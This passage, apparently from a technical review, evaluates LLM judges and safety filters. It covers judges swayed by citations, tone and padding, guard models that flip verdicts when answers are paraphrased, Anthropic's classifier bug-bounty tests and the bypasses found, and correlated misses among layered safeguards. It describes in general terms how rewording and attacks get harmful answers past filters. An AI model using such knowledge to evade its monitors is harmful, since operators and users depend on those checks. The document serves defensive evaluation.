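| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 94 | 27 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71 | 90 | 35 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 87 | 35 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
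| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 88 | 31 | 2 |
| Median of the eight typed decision models | 66 | 81 | 41 | 4 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, favored answers with citations. When the worse answer had a citation, the model's failure rate rose from 41% to 53%, so at least 23% of its failures with the citation were overrides. All the other LLM judges were less likely to choose an answer if it had a citation. A filter using these judges would therefore be more likely to reject a false answer with a made-up source, but also more likely to reject a good answer with a citation, which shifts the risk from missed errors to false alarms.

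This distrust may be justified, because every citation was invented and some were absurd. One credits Nelson Mandela with a 1994 remark about the last step in a young bird's development. But the judges from 2026 also changed about 40% of their verdicts when the better answer had an ordinary-looking book reference, and 31% when it had a web address. A test with real sources would show whether they distrust citations in general.

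The last column of the table comes from a test of overlooked logical errors. CALM replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense but kept its correct result, so a careful judge should switch to the other answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to switch, while the newer LLM judges missed between 1 and 10 flaws per 100 beyond chance. These flaws are easy to spot, however. One rewritten solution uses unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to calculate the price of a pen. Subtle mistakes in a sensible-looking argument could be much harder to catch. Because both answers reach the right result, a judge that overlooks the nonsense still hasn't accepted a wrong result.

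Tone had an even larger effect than citations. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges from 97% to 30%. Rewriting the worse answer in the same tones had almost no effect. But both answers in these items are correct, and one is better because it is clearer and more coherent. An angry or tearful rewrite may make it less clear, so the changed verdicts could be right. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which also suggests that the rewrites differ in more than tone.

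Padding the worse answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, but hardly had that effect on the 2026 judges. Padding the better answer lowered the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 97% to 85%, so newer judges tend to rate padded answers lower.

The typed decision models appeal to operators who are short of time, since the median 2026 LLM judge took six times as long and cost 37 times as much. But they can be more sensitive to certain cues. When told that most people preferred the worse answer, the ordinary language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, two decision models built on it, changed 26 and 27. The cause is unclear because the two kinds of judge differ both in training and in whether they write an explanation. Averaged over all twelve tests, the median decision model changed only slightly more verdicts than the median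 2026 LLM judge, 11.5 per 100 compared with 9.7.

Most cues changed verdicts that were already close. Across most tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that decision models gave with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. An operator could catch many of these flips by sending uncertain verdicts to a slower check. But an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer also flipped confident verdicts, which this system would not recheck.

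### False answers that read well

Results for Jev offer some evidence that good writing can help a worse answer. In an earlier study cited by Lukassen and colleagues, Jev did not favour the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points when the rejected answer was more elaborately written. The writing therefore changed at least 8.8 of every 100 verdicts from right to wrong. However, a rejected answer may be incomplete or unhelpful rather than false.

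Gao and colleagues used answers that were certainly false. They took 50 questions with good answers and had GPT-4o write 11 variants of each, one of which contained a factual error. Six judges then scored every answer from 1 to 10 by itself, which is closer to the work of a filter than choosing between two answers. The error cost the answer more than five points with each of these three judges:

| Judge | Average score, correct answer | Average score, with a factual error | Most that could have scored 9 or 10 (%) |
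|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 4.00 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.20 | 3.38 | 30 |

The last column gives an upper limit calculated from the averages. No score can be lower than 1, so if the average is *m*, the share of answers that score at least 9 can't exceed (*m* − 1)/8. The true share could be zero, but even with an average of 4, a filter with a pass mark of 9 could release a third of the false answers.

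Padding lowered GPT-4o's average score only from 9.12 to 8.78. If presentation normally moves a score by a few tenths and an obvious error moves it by five points, presentation can change the verdict only on answers near the pass mark. It could much more easily hide a subtle error that lowers the score by a single point. An incorrect or irrelevant reference lowered GPT-4o's average to 3.94, about as much as the factual error did, which fits the distrust of citations in the CALM tests.

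These scores are hard to reconcile with how the researchers chose the answers. They kept a variant only if a judge based on GPT-4o still gave it at least 9, so that every variant would look good on the surface. Yet in the main test, GPT-4o gave the variants with errors an average of 4. Either its scores depend heavily on the exact prompt, or the selection didn't work as described. The averages therefore show that modern judges can give low scores to fluent mistakes, but not how reliably they do so.

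The experiment also lacks a badly written version of each false answer, so it can't show whether polish raised the scores. If GPT-4o would have given a clumsy version 2 points instead of 4, the polish helped, though not enough to earn a good score.

Zhou and colleagues did cross correctness with another feature of the text, the language of the answer. They took multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages and had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. In one condition the correct answer was in English and the incorrect one in, say, Swahili. In the other, the languages were reversed. The preference for English is the difference in accuracy:

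preference = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the incorrect answer is in English

If a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and the incorrect one is in another language, but 75% of the time when the languages are swapped, its preference for English is 15 points. Language would then override correctness on at least 15 of every 100 questions, because the judge would accept the false answer in English and reject it in the other language. Most of the judges favoured English answers when the questions were in English. When the questions were in the other language, some still preferred English and others preferred that language.

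A judge might favour English just because English text is more predictable to it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, so low perplexity is a rough proxy for fluency. In M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained on many languages, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge still favoured English when the two answers were equally predictable.

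Stated confidence needs its own test. Gao and colleagues worry that a judge may miss a confidently phrased mistake, but their false and correct answers did not differ in confidence. A matched test would give the judge "The treaty dates from 1658" with "certainly" in one version and "I think" in the other. The closest result in the CALM tests is for fear, which can make an answer sound unsure. When the better answer sounded fearful, the median 2026 judge changed 76% of its verdicts. It also changed 44% when that answer sounded cheerful, so a large part of the reaction was to emotion in general.

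### Three failed exam papers

A law exam in Poland provides an example from outside the laboratory. Members of the country's National Appeal Chamber decide disputes over public contracts, and candidates for the job must write a judgment on an invented case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three language models take the 2025 exam under the same time limits as human candidates. The official examining committee marked the papers:

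| Model | Substance (out of 90) | Language (out of 10) | Total (50 needed to pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The papers by GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet each earned 70% of the marks for language, but only 33% and 26%, respectively, of the marks for substance. The committee gave all three papers zero for their use of legal provisions. It found that Claude 4 Sonnet had cited articles that don't exist and that GPT-4.1 had relied on irrelevant or misapplied rulings.

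Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the papers, using criteria taken from the committee's own documents, and report that its assessments often diverged from the committee's. The study has no matched control, so it is unclear whether the polished legal prose caused the divergence. GPT-4o might instead have misjudged the papers because it doesn't know Polish procurement law well enough, in which case it would have missed the same errors in clumsy prose. An examiner could test this by rewriting each paper in plain language with every legal error intact and having GPT-4o mark it again.

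The marking scheme gives only 10 of its 100 points for language and style, so a judge that scored an answer far too high because of its prose would have to award undeserved points for the law or the facts. Comparing the marks on each criterion before and after the rewrite would show whether this happened.

### Stepwise checking and reference answers

Telling the judge to ignore presentation is simple but unreliable. Every judge in the CALM tests had instructions to ignore the order of the answers, but all eight decision models still changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes that bias by design. Soumik similarly recommends removing formatting before the judge sees the text, so that it can't favor markdown.

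Having the judge analyse the answers step by step before its verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama gained three to four points, too little to be statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed the same. Preferences for markdown also weakened, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both remained far above the human preference of +0.14.

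However, stepwise analysis increased some judges' preference for longer answers. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. An operator who tested only for formatting bias would think the change had made the judge fairer.

A model's verdicts can also agree with people's more often while its bias grows. Soumik's most effective method on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions with human preferences, combined stepwise analysis with a list of scoring criteria and presented the answers in both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%, correcting 69 verdicts and making 23 correct ones wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 71%, the highest agreement in the study. But Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown also rose, from +0.68 to +0.73.

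The combined method also lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. One reason is that the system declares a tie when swapping the order of the two answers changes the verdict, and a tie is always wrong on a benchmark where one answer is better. A filter could instead send such cases to another check, so the loss on LLMBar may overstate the harm.

A reference answer addresses false content more directly. A judge given the correct date of the treaty only needs to compare two dates, however well the wrong one is presented. One of Soumik's methods supplies a reference, but the main comparison leaves it out and covers only the minimal prompt and four other methods. The judge's instructions in the Polish study consisted of a role, marking criteria and scoring rules, so that study doesn't test the value of a reference answer either.

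A live service rarely has a reference answer, because if it did, it could send that to the user instead. It may have source documents, and Microsoft's groundedness detection compares the answer with these. This helps only if the documents cover the disputed claim. If they describe the treaty but leave out its date, the judge can flag the wrong date, 1658, as unsupported, but it would have to flag the correct date, 1648, as well.

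## How well output filters hold up in tests, alone and together

A filter is robust if it keeps giving the right verdict when the wording, topic or source of a text changes. A test of robustness has to measure both how often verdicts change and how often they are correct, because a filter that labels everything "safe" never changes its verdict. Operators who add a second filter to make up for the first one's errors also need to know whether the two fail on the same answers.

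### The same answer in other words

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models on reworded answers. In one example, a guard rated the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% likely to be safe. It rated "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41% likely to be safe and so labelled this second refusal unsafe, perhaps because it contains the word "unsafe".

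For the main test, a small language model answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for studying toxic language. The same model then wrote several paraphrases of each answer and discarded those whose meaning had changed. The researchers grouped the answers by the guard's score for the original wording. They counted an answer as flipped if at least one paraphrase got the opposite label:

| Guard | Flipped, original confidently unsafe (%) | Flipped, original ambiguous (%) | Flipped, original confidently safe (%) |
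|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

A verdict is "confidently unsafe" if the guard gave the original answer at most a 0.25 probability of being safe, and "confidently safe" if it gave at least 0.75. When the answers were slightly reworded, confidently safe verdicts almost never flipped, but between a third and three-quarters of the confidently unsafe ones did. If those answers were harmful, the rewording would have got them past the filter.

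Many of the flipped answers may have been harmless. If most answers in the test were safe, an original with a very low score was often a safe answer whose wording happened to score badly, and almost any paraphrase would raise the score. The flip would then correct a false alarm, as it would for the refusal in the example. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that this group contained few answers. An answer counts as flipped if just one of its paraphrases flips, so the risk from any single rewording is lower than the table suggests.

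### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. For each set of *n* paraphrases with scores *p*ᵢ, they picked a target, *p*\*, and minimised the average distance from it:

loss = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p*\*|

Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases of an answer safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, which have a mean of 0.46 and a median of 0.30. Training on the mean made the guards more consistent, but partly by raising scores so that some guards no longer rated any answer as confidently unsafe. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a human-labelled safety benchmark, fell by about 1%. Training on the median did no better.

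The researchers' own method sets the target by checking whether the scores are lopsided. If a few are much higher than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25. If a few are much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it is the 40th. With these targets, flip rates fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, and the average gain across all six was 1.6 percentage points.

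This training uses no human labels, so it can reinforce mistakes. If a guard passes four wordings of a harmful answer and flags the fifth, the training teaches it to pass the fifth too. The small version of ShieldGemma had the largest drop in flips, 81%, but was still right on only 49% of the BeaverTails answers.

Unfamiliar styles were harder for the guards than ordinary paraphrases. When the researchers rewrote answers as legalese, melodrama, Shakespearean English or pirate talk, the larger Granite Guardian flipped 18.9% of its confident "safe" verdicts, compared with 0.06% for ordinary paraphrases. Training raised this rate to 26.9%, and raised the larger Llama Guard's from 6.5% to 10.0%. But it reduced the share of confident "unsafe" verdicts that flipped, from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard and from 20% to 17% for Granite Guardian. The training therefore gave these two guards some protection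 against overrides in unfamiliar styles, but probably also caused more false alarms.

### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Paraphrases show how a filter copes with accidental changes in wording, but some users of a public service deliberately look for wording that gets past its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to resist such attempts. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the request, and another scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway.

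The paper's main results come from two versions of the system. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unfiltered model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it too strict to use.

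The second version was more practical and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 5,681 attempts of kinds left out of its training data, the system blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on a different system.

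One participant seemed to have beaten the prototype completely. Anthropic traced this to a programming error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each safeguard contributes, using a random sample of the participants' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to about 16% of them. Training the model to refuse lowered this to about 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers that got past both the model's refusals and the input classifier.

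*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four of Anthropic's systems. The last-generation system has separate classifiers for requests and answers. The exchange classifier judges each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. The two-stage cascade runs a small exchange classifier on every exchange and a larger one on those the first flags. In the production system, a probe on the model's internal states replaces the small classifier and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger one.

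Participants again tried to get forbidden answers, this time to eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by participants | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
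| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The drop in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because it depends on so few vulnerabilities. At the last-generation system's rate, testers would expect to find between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Robustness is also harder to compare because the four systems guarded three different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed between rounds.

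Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The improvement within their own table is smaller, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, with participants recruited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. No participant got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in close to full detail. Failure to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, and experts outside the bug-bounty programme did find attacks that worked across questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

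### When two checks miss the same answer

Anthropic's systems combine several checks, on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is each filter's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. It follows that the second filter catches a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of the answers that the first one misses:

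| Correlation between misses | Harmful answers that both filters miss (%) | First filter's misses that the second catches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 27 |
| 0.97 | 9.7 | 3 |

Filters' misses can be correlated even when the filters share no flaw, because some answers are hard for every filter. Suppose two filters work separately, but each misses 70% of the hardest tenth of answers and about 3% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% of answers overall, and both miss the same 5%, so their misses have a correlation of about 0.44.

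Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the version for filters with different miss rates:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

When two filters have different miss rates, a moderate correlation between their misses can mean complete overlap. If one filter misses 10% and the other 2%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.43. At that value, the weaker filter misses everything that the stronger one misses, so adding it doesn't help.

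These formulas apply when either filter can block an answer. A cascade that blocks only when both filters flag an answer will let a harmful one through if either filter misses it. If each filter missed 10% of harmful answers and their misses were independent, the cascade would miss 19%. With a correlation of 0.7 between their misses, it would miss 12.7%, so a cascade works better when its filters tend to miss the same answers. Because a single miss lets a harmful answer through, Anthropic set the first stage of its cascade to flag the vast majority of harmful examples, even though that meant flagging many harmless ones too.

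Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much the failures of seven safeguards overlap when used with Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes and several simpler methods, most of which act on the request rather than the answer. An automated attack tried to get each of 100 harmful requests past each safeguard, and the researchers compared which requests succeeded. With no safeguard, the results of two separate runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above or below that, though the estimates were imprecise. Much of the overlap occurred because some requests were easier to get through than others.

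This result shows that similar topics got through, but the attack used different wording against each safeguard, so a text that got past one might not have got past another. The result therefore doesn't give the *r* that the formula needs. The results for individual safeguards are more useful to an operator. The guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, another safeguard lowered it to 65%, and the other five had no clear effect. Against a second type of attack, the guard model let through 19%.

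Adding safeguards also adds false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from measurements of each safeguard alone that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one processes it.

### Asking the same judge again

The easiest way to add a second check is to run the first one again. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using LLM judges that picked the better of two answers. They sampled several verdicts from one judge, with some randomness, and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, the correlation between a judge's errors from one sample to the next was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. These figures compare repeated verdicts by the same judge, so they don't measure how closely two different models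 from one family agree.

To predict the result of a vote, the researchers assumed that each question has its own probability, *q*, of getting a correct verdict. The values of *q* vary around the judge's overall accuracy, *a*, according to a beta distribution:

*q* ~ Beta(*as*, (1 − *a*)*s*), where *s* = 1/*r* − 1

When *r* is close to 1, nearly every *q* is close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets a given question right almost every time or wrong almost every time. For a judge with 80% accuracy, a majority of three verdicts would be right 89.6% of the time if the verdicts were independent, but only 80.5% of the time if their correlation were 0.7.

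This model fit the real votes well. On LLMBar, its predictions had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions based on independent verdicts. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Upgrading the judge helped more with answer order and padding. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the stronger MiniMax judges changed 12% to 15%. Padding an answer with meaningless text misled the Qwen3 judge 55% of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13% of the time. Juries that mixed model families did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent.

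### Different models, the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem across a much wider range of models. It compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered incorrectly. Two models with no publicly known connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of such questions on one benchmark. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so combining two accurate models may help less than their individual scores suggest.

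In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, partly because the models shared errors and partly because the vote counted weaker models' answers equally with the best one's. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is little evidence of their legal knowledge, because 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time if every question had four options.

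Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether language models catch the errors that a faster judge makes with high confidence. Jev, the typed decision model, and three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave 5,003 verdicts each. Each verdict judged one text on one criterion, such as an essay's grammar. The texts came from nine test sets, seven of which mostly used graded scales.

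From each of those seven sets, the researchers took the 12 wrong verdicts Jev was most confident in, 84 in total. The language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time. The median of their three verdicts matched Jev's error in 82 of the 84 cases and was right in only one.

Those 82 cases come from a sample of only Jev's most confident errors, so they don't give a general failure rate. They make up less than 4% of Jev's roughly 2,200 errors on the seven sets. Across all of those errors, the language models repeated Jev's answer 58% to 68% of the time, depending on the set. All four judges were wrong on 17% to 32% of graded verdicts in six of the sets, and on 64% in the seventh, a set of essays by English learners.

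Some repetition would happen even if the errors were unrelated. For example, judges that tend to grade essays too harshly will often choose the same wrong level. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the expected rate of repetition from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and correct label. For the 84 confident errors, this rate was 50.3%, so the judges' general habits explain about half of the repetition.

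Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the rest. Of the 72 confident errors with several raters, only 10 had unanimous labels, so on the others some raters may have agreed with the models. But the researchers also tested 12 confident errors from HealthBench, a set of chatbot answers about health labelled by physicians. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of them, and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10. These look like real shared mistakes, though the sample is very small.

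If a second judge would repeat the first one's confident errors, the operator loses little by not running it. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent only Jev's uncertain verdicts to the best language model, the combination cost 16% to 48% as much as that model on six of the nine sets and was at most 1.8 points less accurate. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average. The slower check would also have made most of the confident errors in the sample, so those errors were misses by the test used earlier for cascades. Overrides were far more common in Chen's system.

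### A different kind of check

All these judges are models that read the same text. A check that uses other information might fail on different answers. The best measured evidence for this comes from probes. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two external classifiers, both fine-tuned language models, on about 7,000 attempts to get harmful information. The rank correlation between scores was lower for the probe and the better classifier than for the two classifiers. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe and the better classifier together also let fewer attacks through than the two classifiers together.

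The equal refusal rates help make this comparison fair, but the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which favours the combinations over single filters. This probably made little difference, because equal weights worked nearly as well for combining the probe and the classifier.

The probe also needs very little extra computation, because the answering model has already computed the internal states it uses. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small external model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

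Not every probe adds this kind of protection. One of the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but blocked none of the prompts generated by the automated attack. That probe used only one layer of the model, while Anthropic's used all of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe did worse with fewer layers.

Probes can also fail without an attack. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo can sharply change a model's internal state at the affected word, which breaks probes that read only that position. The effect fades within a few tokens, so reading the state slightly later fixes the problem. Anthropic's probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, which should also reduce the effect of typos.

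For retrieval (looking up source documents) and code execution, the argument still rests more on reasoning than on measured correlations. A program that multiplies 17 by 6 returns 102 no matter how confident or fluent the model's wrong answer was. But if the same model misreads the question and then writes the program, the program may run correctly and still do the wrong calculation. Retrieval depends on finding the right document, and in an experiment by She and colleagues, even irrelevant documents could flip a guard's verdict.

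A researcher could easily measure the overlap by running an LLM judge and a code-based check on the same 100 wrong answers and recording which ones each passes. If each passes ten and three of those are the same, the correlation is about 0.22, and the second check catches seven of the ten errors that the first missed.
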